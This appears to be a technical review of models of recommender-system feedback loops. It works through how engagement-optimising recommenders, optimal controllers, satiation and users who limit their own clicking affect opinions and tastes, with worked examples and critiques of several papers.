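The click rule may matter more than the number of stances. Under Rossi and colleagues' rule, a reader at 0.30 is more likely to click on an article at 1 than on one at 0.30, so a recommender that had moderate articles would learn not to recommend them. Davidson and Ye's users are most likely to press "like" on content close to their own view, but they watch strong content on their own side for longer. A recommender would keep the reader near her current view if it used a measure of engagement that peaks at agreement, but would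 pull her towards the extreme if the measure rose with the strength of the content.

Another assumption is that a headline alone changes her opinion. Rossi and colleagues call this conservative, arguing that if only the articles she read could influence her, the bias could only be stronger. That is true of a random feed, but it doesn't seem to hold for the recommender's own effect. Suppose an article pulls on the reader only if she clicks. A supportive article then has a (1 + o)/2 chance of pulling her over a distance of 1 − o, and an opposing one has a (1 − o)/2 chance of pulling her over a distance of 1 + o. Ignoring random fluctuations, she rests on the supportive side where

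0.30 − o + 0.45(1 − o²) = 0,

which is at about 0.59. Random articles would now leave her at 0.30 instead of 0.15, so the distortion is 0.29 and not 0.45. On the opposing side she rests at −0.14, with a distortion of 0.44, and the band in which both sides are possible is half as wide. Ignoring articles protects her to some degree.

The recommender also counts every article it has ever shown. After 1,000 articles, one more click on the side it usually shows changes that side's share by about a thousandth at most. If it counted only the last 100 articles, about five would come from the neglected side. For a reader at −0.30, the neglected supportive side would need at least four clicks out of five to move ahead, and the chance of that is about 5 per cent. For a reader at 0.60, the neglected opposing side would need all five clicks, and the chance of that is about one in 3,000. A shorter memory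 would thus make it easier for the recommender to switch away from the wrong side than from the right one.

The formulas for the average opinion also hold only if one side leads at every step after the opening, and they don't give the probability that this happens. Rossi and colleagues use simulations, including a sweep over 116 combinations of the weights, to support the claim that runs divide into two groups, but they don't prove it. The simulations lasted up to 5,000 steps, so they don't rule out a rare late change of side.

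This result depends mostly on the anchor being fixed. If the anchor moved towards her current opinion, however slowly, the reader on the supportive side would settle only when her anchor, her opinion and the average article were all at 0.9. The distortion would then move her 0.60 from her starting view, instead of 0.30. The model leaves out friends and family, who might hold the anchor in place, and Rossi and colleagues list the missing social influences as a limitation.

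### When the recommender is an optimal controller

Rossi and colleagues' recommender compares two click records and looks no further. In 2026 Mariano and Frasca replaced it with an optimal controller, a system that has full information about the user's opinion and her update rule and chooses its recommendations to minimise a cost added up over all future time. Their model covers many users and topics. For one user and one topic it reduces to

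dx/dt = a(x₀ − x) + (u − x),

where x is her opinion, x₀ her anchor, a the strength of the anchor and u the stance of the recommendation. It has the same two opposing pulls as before, in continuous time, but u can now take any value, however extreme. At each moment the cost is

−e·xu + p·x² + d(x − x₀)² + r·u².

The weight e rewards content that agrees with the user's opinion, with agreement standing in for engagement. The other weights penalise extreme opinions (p), departure from the opinion she would hold without recommendations (d) and strong content (r).

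Mariano and Frasca show that this is a well-behaved problem if

d + p > e²/(4r).

At opinion x, the content with the highest reward, net of its own penalty, is u = ex/(2r), which gives a net reward of e²x²/(4r). If this net reward exceeds (d + p)x², a more extreme opinion lowers the cost function, so the penalties meant to restrain the system no longer do.

Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, add a penalty m(u − x)² on content far from her present view. The condition becomes

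d + p + m > (e + 2m)²/(4(r + m)).

Such a penalty can allow a larger engagement reward, but only up to a limit. As m becomes very large, the content is forced to match her opinion, and the condition approaches e < d + p + r.

*Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) splits the problem into two calculations when the condition holds. One finds the best steady state, and the other finds how strongly the recommendations should respond when the user moves away from it. The loop then converges to that steady state.

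A reader's opinion can converge without staying near her starting view. For example, one reader might have x₀ = 0.30 and a = 1, so that anchor and content pull equally hard, as in the worked case. For illustration, p and d are 0.5, r is 1 and m is 0. To hold her at x, the content has to be at u = 2x − 0.3. Substituting this into the cost and minimising gives a resting opinion of (1.5 − 0.3e)/(10 − 4e).

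| Engagement weight e | Stance shown | Resting opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1.67 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 2.3 | 1.73 | 1.01 |
| 2.5 | none | none |

With no reward for engagement, the controller shows neutral content and she ends up where random articles would have left her. The condition requires e to be below 2. Just under that limit, her resting opinion is almost 0.45, three times as far from neutral as with no engagement reward. The condition is cautious for this reader, since the loop still converges between 2 and 2.5 because her anchor pulls her back toward her starting view. By 2.3, however, her resting opinion is off the scale. Mariano and Frasca recommend the condition as a guardrail for choosing the weights.

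Beyond the guardrail, they describe five ways the design can fail, which they call pathological. Four of their examples have a single user with opinions on two topics. These examples are easier to follow using the threshold from the teaching example, where the reader's view had no finite resting point once the articles were 1 + a/k times as strong as her view. Here the content's pull, k, is 1, so the threshold is 1 + a.

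In one example, a is 1 and the cost for one topic is (u − gx)², with g above 2. This cost is zero whenever the content is g times as strong as her opinion, however extreme that opinion is. Her opinion on that topic therefore grows without limit under the optimal policy, because stopping it would add to the cost. Her opinion on the other topic settles. In a related example, the two topics influence each other and both opinions grow without limit.

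Another example has no optimal policy at all. For the topic that causes the trouble, a is 2 and the cost is 3x² − 4xu + u². Content exactly three times as strong as her opinion holds the opinion in place, at a cost of zero. Slightly weaker content lets it return to neutral, and the cost is below zero all the way back. The slower the return, the lower the total, yet if she never returns the total is zero again. Every policy can therefore be improved by making her return a little slower. (The version of this example in the March paper has different weights, under which content at three times her opinion makes the opinion grow and lowers the cost without limit.)

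The remaining single-user example is exactly at the threshold, with a = 1 and content twice as strong as her opinion. Her anchor adds a constant push, so her opinion moves away from neutral at a steady speed, as it did in the teaching example at g = 1.5. Each step lowers the cost by the same amount, so there is no best place to stop. Mariano and Frasca show that the usual steady policy, a fixed response to her opinion plus a constant, cannot solve the problem.

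A platform would need to know a good deal about the reader to get into this kind of trouble. The controller in the model is given her exact opinion and the strength of her anchor, whereas a real system has only clicks. De Pasquale and colleagues write that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, which can in principle optimise long-run results, remain largely experimental. Mariano and Frasca also list the unlimited strength of the content as a simplification. If no content is stronger than 1, the reader with x₀ = 0.30 and a = 1 can't be held beyond (0.30 + 1)/2 = 0.65, whatever weights the platform chooses. Rossi and colleagues' much simpler recommender also brings her to 0.65 when it stops exploring.

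## What happens when tastes have many dimensions?

The models so far represent the user's state as a single number, or as a separate number for each item. Many recommenders instead describe both people and items with vectors, which are lists of numbers. One number in a film's vector might measure romance and another suspense, and a viewer's taste vector records how much she likes each. Films share these attributes, so a romantic thriller that changes her taste also changes how she will respond to other romances and thrillers.

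The user's rating of an item is represented by the inner product u·v of her taste vector u and the item vector v, which is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. If both vectors have length one, the inner product is the cosine of the angle between them. She then rates a film 1 if its vector points the same way as her taste vector, 0 if the two are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

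Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, take their update rule from a 2019 model of opinion polarisation by Jan Hązła and colleagues. The rule expresses biased assimilation, which means that she moves towards content she already likes and away from content she already dislikes. After she sees v, her taste becomes

u' ∝ u + η(u·v)v,

where η is her sensitivity and the sign ∝ means that the model rescales the arrow to length one. Only the direction of her taste can change, so nothing here grows without bound as interests do in Jiang and colleagues' model.

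### One item, many times

Suppose the system keeps showing an item v that she likes, at an angle A from her taste. Split u into a part along v, of length cos A, and a part at right angles to v, of length sin A. Since u·v is cos A, the update adds η cos A to the first part and leaves the second alone. The two parts are now (1 + η) cos A and sin A. Rescaling shrinks both by the same factor, so

tan A' = tan A / (1 + η).

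If she dislikes the item, the same calculation holds with −v in place of v. Each showing therefore divides the tangent of the angle between u and the nearer of v and −v by 1 + η. With η = 0.1 (an illustrative value, not a measured one), ten showings divide the tangent by 2.59, so an angle of 30 degrees falls to about 12.5 degrees.

| Showings | Start at 30° | Start at 60° | Start at 89° |
|---|---|---|---|
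| 10 | 12.5° | 33.7° | 87.4° |
| 20 | 4.9° | 14.4° | 83.3° |
| 50 | 0.3° | 0.8° | 26.0° |

A viewer whose taste starts at 89 degrees to the film barely likes it, and her taste hardly changes over the first 20 showings. After 50 she likes the film very much. If she had started at 91 degrees, she would have come to dislike it just as strongly. Her rating never changes sign, so this is lock-in with two possible end states, v and −v. A taste at exactly 90 degrees doesn't change, but that fixed point is unstable.

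People may become less impressionable with experience. If her sensitivity starts at 0.1 and falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of items she has seen, she still ends up at v, but the change that took ten showings now takes about 8,400. A faster decline can stop her short of the item. If she starts 30 degrees away and each showing reduces her sensitivity by 10 per cent, she never gets closer than about 12 degrees.

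### A feed that ignores the viewer

According to Dean and Morgenstern, Hązła and colleagues found that an audience whose members all see the same items almost surely ends up divided between two opposite poles, even when the items are picked at random.

If a viewer's sensitivity stays constant, her taste never settles, because each new item moves it and evenly spread items favour no direction. But any two people who see the same items end up in full agreement or full opposition, wherever they began. In the long run, the items she happened to see therefore narrow her taste to one of two opposite directions, and her starting taste determines which.

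With two-dimensional tastes and η = 0.1, the rule implies that the sine of the angle between two viewers' tastes halves about every 305 random items on average. This is much slower than when both viewers repeatedly see one film that they like, in which case the angle halves about every seven viewings.

### Why pleasing her becomes almost trivial

Dean and Morgenstern first consider a system that wants the highest possible ratings. They measure its performance by regret, the total shortfall from a perfect rating of 1 at every step. If one film appears every time and her starting angle from it is A, below 90 degrees, her regret over an unlimited future is at most

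((1 + η)² / (η² + 2η)) · tan²A.

For η = 0.1 and a starting angle of 30 degrees, this comes to 1.9, while her ratings actually add up to 0.85. The next table compares this with a viewer whose taste stays fixed.

| Starting angle | Regret after 1,000 showings, fixed taste | Regret after 1,000 showings, taste that follows |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 134 | 0.85 |
| 60° | 500 | 4.5 |
| 80° | 826 | 13 |

When a viewer's taste is fixed, the system's whole task is to match films to it. But if her taste moves toward what she is shown, the system only has to find a film she likes at least slightly and keep showing it. Choosing a film she barely likes lowers the score by 13 points out of 1,000, and nearly all of that loss occurs in the first few dozen showings.

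Even if the system doesn't know which side that is, it can find out from her ratings. Dean and Morgenstern give it two films that point in broadly opposite directions, one she likes and one she dislikes. It picks one at random, shows it for a while and adds up her noisy ratings. If the total is negative, it switches to the other film for good. Starting with the wrong film does no lasting harm, because it pushes her away from that film and she goes on liking the other. Expected regret then grows only with the logarithm of the number of showings.

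Dean and Morgenstern conclude that, with such tastes, a system can succeed by learning very little about its user and changing her instead. After the first test of two films, the loop is open, meaning that the system no longer uses her responses to choose what to recommend. Her ratings at the end are sincere, since she loves the film, but they don't show that her taste once pointed 80 degrees away.

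### A mix of items that holds a taste still

Dean and Morgenstern then change the system's goal to keeping her taste close to where it started. Always showing her the nearest film fails unless that film matches her taste exactly, because her taste eventually moves to match the film. If the film is only 5 degrees away, the shift may not matter much. But the number of films needed to have one within 5 degrees of every possible taste grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

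A random mix can do better. Suppose the system picks item vᵢ with probability αᵢ each time. Before rescaling, her next taste is on average

u + η Σ αᵢ(u·vᵢ)vᵢ = (I + ηS)u, with S = Σ αᵢ vᵢvᵢᵀ.

The matrix vvᵀ turns u into (u·v)v, S is the average of these matrices over the mix, and I is the matrix that changes nothing. For her direction to stay the same on average, the push Su has to point along u itself:

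Su = λu.

In other words, u must be an eigenvector of S, a direction that the matrix stretches without turning.

In two dimensions, an item at an angle Aᵢ from her taste pushes her sideways in proportion to cos Aᵢ · sin Aᵢ, or half of sin 2Aᵢ. These pushes must cancel, so the probabilities αᵢ have to satisfy Σ αᵢ sin 2Aᵢ = 0. If one film lies 20 degrees to the left of her taste and another 60 degrees to the right, the system has to show the left one about 57 per cent of the time.

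For her taste to stay put, the sideways pushes must cancel and the balance must also be stable. If two films lie 60 degrees to either side of her taste and each is shown half the time, the sideways pushes cancel exactly. But if chance moves her taste slightly to the left, she likes the left film more and the right one less, and the next pushes move her taste further left. Her taste ends up at right angles to where it started, and she likes one film and dislikes the other. To avoid this, λ must be the largest eigenvalue of S. For two films at equal angles on either side of her taste, that means each must be within 45 degrees of it.

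A mix of films can hold a viewer's taste in place only if her taste is a combination of the available films with positive weights. A film she dislikes counts as its opposite, because showing it to her pushes her taste away from it. Films far from her taste also can't carry too much of the weight, for the reason just given. Dean and Morgenstern turn both requirements into a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve, either finding suitable probabilities or establishing that there are none.

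The system also needs every item's vector and her starting taste. It can choose the mix without η, but it needs η to estimate her starting taste from ratings, because each film it shows her to measure her taste also changes that taste. Dean and Morgenstern prove that if the films shown cover all the dimensions and the ratings contain no noise, no other starting taste close to the true one would have produced the same ratings. They leave noisy ratings to future work.

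If her sensitivity is constant, the mix keeps her taste moving but close to where it started. With films 30 degrees to either side, her taste typically strays about 7 degrees from its starting point when η = 0.1 and about 2.5 degrees when η = 0.01.

For a sensitivity of η/(t + s), Dean and Morgenstern prove that her taste converges with high probability to the eigenvector of S with the largest eigenvalue, provided that she starts within 45 degrees of it, that eigenvalue is clearly larger than the next one, and s is large. The result concerns the very long run, because their bound on the remaining error is uninformative until she has seen about 29·s items. Their condition on s also contains a constant that they know only to be below 175. Even if that constant were 1, the bound would first become informative at 95 per cent confidence after about 60,000 items. They note that the conditions could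 be relaxed, and in an illustration with 100 simulated runs the taste did approach its target.

This restraint would lower the platform's total ratings. With the two films at 30 degrees, her average rating stays near 0.87, and the platform loses about 134 points per 1,000 showings. If it repeated one of the films instead, it would lose less than one point in total. A system that optimizes only for ratings will therefore change her tastes.

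### When the system estimates a taste that moves

Real systems have to estimate a taste vector from clicks or ratings, and the taste may change while they do so. In the model of Kalimeris and colleagues, the recommender uses matrix factorisation, a standard method that learns vectors for users and items from a table of past reactions. If θ is the estimated taste vector of a user, an item with vector v has the score s = θ·v. The system estimates the probability that she will like the item as φ(s), where φ is the same S-shaped function as in Jiang and colleagues' simulation. It shows each item with a probability proportional to e^(κs), where κ sets how strongly it favours high-scoring items. When κ is 0 it picks at random, and when κ is very high it always shows the top item.

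The user's true probability of liking an item runs slightly ahead of the system's expectation:

φ(s) + γ · m · 2.33 · s · e^(−s²),

where γ, between 0 and 1, is her sensitivity and m is the smaller of φ(s) and 1 − φ(s). Take γ = 0.5 and an item with a score of 1. The system expects her to like it 73 per cent of the time, and she likes it 85 per cent of the time. It corrects the error by lengthening θ, which raises the score. But her true probability depends on the score, so she is ahead again. For items with negative scores she is always a little more negative than expected.

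Kalimeris and colleagues prove that if the items cover all the dimensions, the only fixed point is θ = 0, where the user has no preferences. This fixed point is unstable because the average update lengthens the estimate from any other starting point. They don't prove how fast the estimate grows.

The further claim that every nonzero score moves away from zero when the item vectors are uncorrelated isn't true in general. The proof requires as many dimensions as items, but the model assumes far fewer. For example, three item vectors spaced 120 degrees apart, suitably scaled, meet the stated condition. If θ has length one and lies 35 degrees from the first vector and 85 degrees from the second, then at κ = 2 the second item's small positive score falls toward zero. This happens because the system mostly shows the first item, and the two vectors point in partly opposite directions.

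A deeper problem is that the user has no taste of her own in this model. Her preferences are by definition the system's estimate plus a drift. If an engineer accidentally reset θ to zero, the user would become indifferent to everything. The model therefore can't represent a system that is badly wrong about someone, or the difference between a system that learns a taste and one that creates it.

Kalimeris and colleagues also ran simulations with 15 dimensions, on 100,000 artificial items and on real ratings of films and songs, using the 50 most active users in each collection. On average, predicted probabilities moved towards 1 for liked items and towards 0 for disliked ones. Recommendations became concentrated on items close to the initial estimate, and faster at higher κ. On the artificial data, however, higher κ made the estimate grow more slowly. In another test, simulated users started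 with a leaning towards a rare type of content. Even when this content made up only 0.1 per cent of the items, the system showed it more and more often, reaching it through ordinary items that resembled it.

Drift in the user's tastes seems to cause much of this effect. *Crank up the volume* (2019) tested several recommenders on film data while holding users' tastes fixed. Action films made up 67.5 per cent of the users' original preferences between action and romance. No matrix factorisation method significantly raised that share in its recommendations, and two methods significantly lowered it.

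Kalimeris and colleagues also ran an experiment on Facebook's video recommender. They selected users for whom borderline nudity made up more than 25 per cent of the videos shown over a week. For 37,000 of them, the system cut the scores of such videos to a tenth, and another 37,000 served as a control group. Over three weeks, the treated users saw less and less of this content compared with the control group, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2 per cent. We would expect such a widening gap if the loop had been reinforcing itself. But the experiment measured views and interactions, so it can't show whether the users' tastes changed or only the system's record of them. The rise in interactions also suggests that the system had been showing these users more of the content than they wanted, which can't happen in the model.

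### A system that is wrong about the user and still learns her taste

Lankireddy and colleagues give the user a separate taste vector. It moves towards whatever she sees, whether or not she likes it:

u' = u + β(v − u).

The user's sensitivity β falls roughly in proportion to 1/t. The system picks items by the same rule as Kalimeris and colleagues' model, but fits θ to all her past ratings as if her taste had never changed.

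At any resting point the estimate and the taste are equal, so this mistaken assumption doesn't stop the system from learning what she likes. In the long run her taste also lies within the range that the items span, because it has become an average of what she saw. The resting points are the solutions of

u = Σ πᵢ(u)vᵢ,

where πᵢ(u) is the probability that the system shows item i when its estimate is u. She rests where her taste equals the average item that this taste leads the system to show.

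The simplest case has one dimension and two items, +1 and −1. The equation becomes u = tanh(κu), where tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and has slope 1 at zero. If κ is 1 or less, the only solution is 0. At κ = 1.2 there are also solutions at about 0.66 and −0.66, and at κ = 2 they are at about 0.96 and −0.96. Between them, 0 is now unstable. A small positive estimate leads the system to show +1 so often that the average item lies beyond the estimate, which pulls her taste further up, and the estimate follows. (Lankireddy and colleagues claim that every resting point is stable, but their proof omits this effect.)

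For any set of items, they prove that there is exactly one resting point if

κ < 2/L,

where L is the largest eigenvalue of the sum of all the matrices vᵢvᵢᵀ. In the two-item case L is 2, and the condition gives the true threshold of 1. Usually it is far too cautious. In their example with three items in two dimensions, it guarantees a single resting point only below κ = 1, yet three simulated users with different starting tastes still ended up at the same place at κ = 7. At κ = 8 they separated. Stocking every film twice would change nothing about the mix she sees, but it would halve the bound.

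As κ becomes very large, the resting points approach single items, or averages of items that tie for first place. The system then keeps showing the viewer one kind of item, and her early ratings influence which kind. In this sense, less exploration polarises tastes in their model. But more exploration doesn't preserve her tastes. At κ = 0 every user's tastes end up at the average of the whole catalogue, which may be further from where a viewer with unusual tastes started than her favourite film is. Their model has no equivalent of the anchor in Rossi and colleagues' model, which pulls a user back towards her starting point.

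### Where the models disagree

| Model | Conditions | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| Dean and Morgenstern, one repeated item | Initial rating not zero; sensitivity constant or falling as 1/t | Taste converges to v if she liked it, to −v if not |
| Dean and Morgenstern, fixed random mix | Sensitivity falls as 1/t; start within 45° of the leading eigenvector; s and the gap between eigenvalues large enough | Taste converges to that eigenvector with high probability |
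| Kalimeris and colleagues | Items cover all dimensions; estimate not zero | No resting point; the estimate lengthens at every average update |
| Lankireddy and colleagues, κ < 2/L | Sensitivity falls roughly as 1/t; items cover all dimensions | One resting point, though they don't prove that every path reaches it |
| Lankireddy and colleagues, high κ | The same | Often several resting points, close to single items |

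Kalimeris and colleagues' finding of no stable resting point conflicts less than it seems to with Dean and Morgenstern's finding of convergence. In both models, the average update multiplies a vector by the identity matrix plus a positive combination of the matrices vvᵀ. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that the vector's length grows, whereas Dean and Morgenstern rescale the result and follow its direction, which can settle even if the length grows forever.

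The models make opposite predictions about content that the user dislikes. Suppose she rates a film at −0.5 and the system shows it to her ten times. Under biased assimilation with η = 0.1, her rating falls to −0.83. Under Lankireddy and colleagues' rule with β held at 0.1, it rises to 0.48. Kalimeris and colleagues' model agrees with biased assimilation, since its users are more negative than expected about anything with a negative score. The difference matters most when a recommender guesses wrong early on. If seeing the film makes her dislike it more, the system can detect the mistake from her falling ratings and drop the film. If seeing it makes her come to like it, the system has no reason to stop showing it.

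## What if the user tires of what is shown, or stops responding?

Ten showings of the same film could also bore the user. Most of the results that predict runaway feedback leave out boredom. Curmei and colleagues instead took three update rules from experimental psychology. In *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020) studied a fourth, in which enjoyment falls with repetition and recovers with rest.

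| Rule | What it claims about people | Feedback | Result if the system always shows the top-rated item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mere exposure | They come to like what they see often | Reinforcing | Taste settles at one item |
| Operant conditioning | They turn towards what pleasantly surprises them and away from what disappoints them | Reinforcing, until expectations catch up | Interest rises, collapses and starts again |
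| Hedonic adaptation | Changes in how much they like things fade | Self-correcting | Taste returns to its baseline |
| Satiation | They tire of an item and recover when it is absent | Self-correcting | The system rotates among similar items |

None of the four lets a taste grow without limit.

### How the four rules work

Here π is the user's taste vector, v is the item's vector, and the step size k lies between 0 and 1. Under mere exposure, her next taste is

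π' = π + k(v − π).

Lankireddy and colleagues use the same rule, but with a step size that shrinks over time. When Curmei and colleagues kept the step size constant, tastes settled only if the system ended up repeating one item. They also tried a system that favours highly rated items without always picking the top one. With 1,000 items scattered evenly in all directions, the user's taste wandered through the whole range.

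This happens because the system responds only to the direction of her estimated taste, with a strength κ. If the items follow a normal distribution with variance 1 in each direction, then for moderate κ the average item shown lies about κ from the centre, on her side, and her taste settles at about that distance. But no direction is special, so her taste drifts randomly around a circle, and there is no lock-in even though the feedback is reinforcing at every step.

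Curmei and colleagues then restricted the system to items in the direction her taste had just moved. This moved her around the circle faster and raised both her average rating and the variety of what she saw. With fixed tastes, the restriction made the system worse, so the whole gain came from changing the user. A platform that tracked only ratings and variety would still count it as an improvement.

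Operant conditioning is the effect that B. F. Skinner studied in rats, which pressed a button more and more often when it released food. In the version for recommenders, the user compares her rating with what she has come to expect, a weighted average of her past ratings in which recent ones count most. Her surprise s is the arctangent of the difference, and her next taste is

π' = π + k·|s|·(±v − π),

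with a plus sign for a pleasant surprise and a minus sign for a disappointment. (The formula for s as printed subtracts the other way round, which would reverse the effect that the paper describes.)

Suppose her interest is 0.5 on a scale where the item, v, is at 1 and −v is at −1, and k is 0.1. If she expected 0.2, her interest rises by 0.015. If she expected 0.8, it falls by 0.044, three times as much, because 0.5 is three times as far from −v as from v. At an interest of 0.9, a disappointment moves her 19 times as far as an equally large pleasant surprise.

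This imbalance produces the cycle. At first each showing pleases her more than the last, and the system keeps repeating the item. Her expectations rise too, until a slightly low rating disappoints her. Her interest drops, but her expectations fall more slowly, so the next showing disappoints her even more. She ends up indifferent to everything. Once her expectations fade, some other item can pleasantly surprise her, and the cycle begins again. Curmei and colleagues found no such cycles in the psychological studies they reviewed, and they suggest that their formula may be at fault.

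Hedonic adaptation is the pull back from the teaching example:

π' = π + k(π̄ − π),

where π̄ is a fixed baseline. On its own, it takes her back to π̄ whatever the system shows. In combination with mere exposure, it only limits how far she goes. If the step size is 0.1 for exposure and 0.01 for adaptation, endless showings of one item still move her 91 per cent of the way from her baseline to the item.

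Satiation explains some of the experiments cited for this rule at least as well as the rule does. In one, listeners' enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points on a 100-point scale between ten seconds and one minute into the song. The equation for hedonic adaptation can't explain why listening itself would cause the fall, because the pull in that equation doesn't depend on what the listener hears.

Satiation needs a second quantity. In Liu and colleagues' model, each item has a satiation level s, which starts at zero. Leaving out chance, it changes by

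s' = γ(s + 1) if the system shows the item, and s' = γs if it doesn't,

where γ, between 0 and 1, is the share of satiation that she carries over to the next step. Her enjoyment is b − λs, where b is her enjoyment of the item when fresh and λ is how strongly satiation affects her.

In one of their illustrations, b and λ are both 3 and γ is 0.5. Without the noise, her enjoyment over successive showings is 3, 1.5, 0.75 and so on, falling towards zero. If the system then skips the item once, her enjoyment at the next showing is back to 1.5, and if it skips twice, 2.25. If the system alternates two equally good items, her enjoyment is 2 each time, and if it rotates five, 2.9.

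A system that always picks what she would enjoy most at that moment automatically produces this rotation. Liu and colleagues prove that if all items have the same b, λ and γ, no other sequence gives her more total enjoyment. If items differ, letting a favourite rest for longer can be better. If one item is good enough, she would still enjoy it more than the others even when she is tired of it, so the system keeps showing it and her enjoyment settles at a low level.

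Since b never changes, satiation causes no permanent drift. Liu and colleagues' model also treats items separately, so it doesn't capture their example of a diner who has had too much pizza at one restaurant and would probably avoid the pizza at another. *Ex2Vec* (2023) notes that people often replay a song, whereas with books and films repetition appears only at a more general level. A model of satiation for books and films would therefore need to track categories as well as single titles.

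### A user who limits her own clicking

Tiredness slows the loop without any effort from the user. She could also slow it on purpose, by ignoring recommendations when she notices that her opinion has moved. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, start from the anchored model of Rossi and colleagues but let an item influence her only if she clicks. If she ignores it, her next opinion is

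(αx₀ + βx)/(α + β),

where x₀ is her original opinion, x is her present one, and α and β are again the weights of the anchor and of memory. Each item she ignores therefore brings her closer to x₀.

They divide time into blocks and compare three kinds of user. A passive user clicks on the same number of items in every block. A second user halves her clicks with each block until she stops. A third, the adaptive user, checks her opinion at the end of each block and cuts her clicks by a fixed number only if it is too far from x₀.

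In the main example, the user starts with an opinion of −1 and the system always recommends content at +1. The weights α and β are 0.25 and 0.2, and the content has the remaining weight of 0.55. Blocks have eight items, and all three users begin by clicking on everything. The adaptive user drops three clicks whenever her opinion is at least 0.1 away from her original one. The equations give the following long-run results.

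| Clicking policy | Clicks per block | Distance from x₀ at the end of a block | Largest distance within a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 8 | 1.375 | 1.375 |
| Halving | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adaptive | 2 | 0.01 | 1.32 |

Under the adaptive policy, two clicks move this user's opinion from −1 to 0.32, across the middle of the scale, and six ignored items then bring it back. The policy looks almost ideal at the end of a block, but averaged over the block, she is 0.43 away from her original opinion.

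Mollabagher and Naghizadeh score each user by her share of clicks minus her final distance from x₀, each weighted by one half in this example. If every click is worth 1, the passive user scores −0.19, the user who quits scores 0 and the adaptive user scores 0.12. If the score used the average distance instead, the adaptive user would score −0.09 and would do better to quit.

The quick recovery comes from the assumption that α is at least as large as β, so each ignored item removes at least half of the drift. People's opinions probably don't recover that fast. With the slower weights used earlier for the anchored reader (0.005 for the anchor, 0.99 for memory and 0.005 for the article), removing half takes about 138 ignored items. With these weights, the adaptive user never moves more than about 0.2 from her starting view, but she can't recover between checks, so she cuts her clicks to zero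 after four blocks. She doesn't start clicking again once her opinion has returned, because the policy has no rule for raising her clicks.

In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025), the user clicks with some probability, which she divides by a constant each time she finds her opinion outside her tolerance. The paper proves that if clicking on everything would take her opinion beyond her tolerance, her click probability falls to zero with probability 1. However low the probability gets, a run of clicks long enough to push her opinion past her tolerance will eventually occur and cause another cut. The tolerance therefore doesn't keep use at a moderate level, although it did with fixed blocks.

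The decline can be slow, though. In one of their settings, without influence from other people, every click takes the user outside her tolerance and divides her click probability by 1.2. If that probability starts at 0.9, she makes her 20th click after about 207 items on average, and the probability is then just over 2 per cent. Her opinion returns to x₀ in the long run. If her friends keep clicking and she listens to them, their opinions continue to influence hers.

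### What the defence requires

These results hold for an open loop, in which the system recommends the same content forever. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh also simulated a system that tries random content at intervals and otherwise repeats whatever has worked best.

In the version with fixed blocks, new content caused sudden jumps in the opinions of users who were still clicking, and the adaptive user cut her clicks further. The opinion of the user who had already stopped clicking didn't change. In the version with random clicking, exploration led to fewer cuts in clicking, which the researchers attribute to the system finding content closer to the user's view. A simpler explanation may be that the user was at −1 and the fixed recommendation at +1, as far from her as possible, so any other content was closer. Her click probability also didn't depend on the content, so the system had little to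 learn from. The researchers leave a system that adapts its recommendations to her shifting opinion for future work.

The adaptive user must also know her present opinion, remember her original one and compare the two often enough. Memory may be the weak point. With the slower weights, even a user who clicks on everything sees her opinion move by less than 0.08 in any block of eight items, so if she compares it with her opinion at the last check instead of her original one, the difference never reaches the tolerance of 0.1. She keeps clicking on everything, and her opinion ends up 1.0 away from where it started, half the width of the scale.

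*A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) gives some reason to doubt people's memory for their own tastes. Participants rated 50 comics in less than half an hour, with different algorithms choosing the comics for different groups. The least satisfied group was also the worst at recalling its earlier ratings, though the researchers treat this part of their study as exploratory.

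Even with a perfect memory, she would also have to know why her opinion had changed. The policy treats every large move away from x₀ as harm. Under it, a reader who came to support the congestion charge because a trial had gone well would read less about it.

### The same feed with two kinds of user

In this example, whose numbers are again only illustrative, a listener clicks on jazz songs with probability 0.6 and on folk songs with probability 0.5. The system always knows both current probabilities and plays the genre with the higher one. With reinforcement, each song closes 2 per cent of the gap between her probability for that genre and 1. With satiation, γ is 0.95 and λ is 0.01.

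| | Reinforcement | Satiation |
|---|---|---|
| Click probability for jazz at the start | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| First 15 songs | All jazz | All jazz |
| Expected clicks on those songs | 9.8 | 8.2 |
| Click probability for jazz after them | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Long-run playlist | All jazz | Three jazz songs, then one folk song, repeated |
| Long-run click probability for jazz | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| Click probability for jazz after a long break | 1.00 | 0.60 |

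In the long run, the first listener hears only jazz and clicks on all of it. The second hears a mixture, clicks on less than half of it, and goes back to her old taste if she takes a break. But over the first 15 songs their playlists are identical, and their expected click counts differ by 1.6. Chance typically moves each count by nearly two. Even the best possible guess at which listener gave those 15 responses would be wrong about one time in three.

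If the system played jazz for 50 songs, the expected click counts for the two listeners would be 37 and 24, and random variation would rarely hide the difference. But this system starts mixing in other music for the second listener after 15 songs, so it would never observe her response to 50 jazz songs in a row. It is also given her exact click probabilities, whereas a real system would have to estimate them from the same few clicks.

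### Why a short record can mislead

A longer record may still mislead if one person follows both rules in turn. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne proposed that familiarity first makes people like something more and tedium later makes them like it less. Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2022), in *Discovery Dynamics*, looked for this pattern in the records of 125,000 users of a music streaming service. Each user had encountered at least one of 124 newly released songs 40 times within two months. The share who played a song for at least 30 seconds rose at first, peaked at about the 12th encounter and then fell. For classic rock albums, which most listeners presumably knew already, the share fell throughout.

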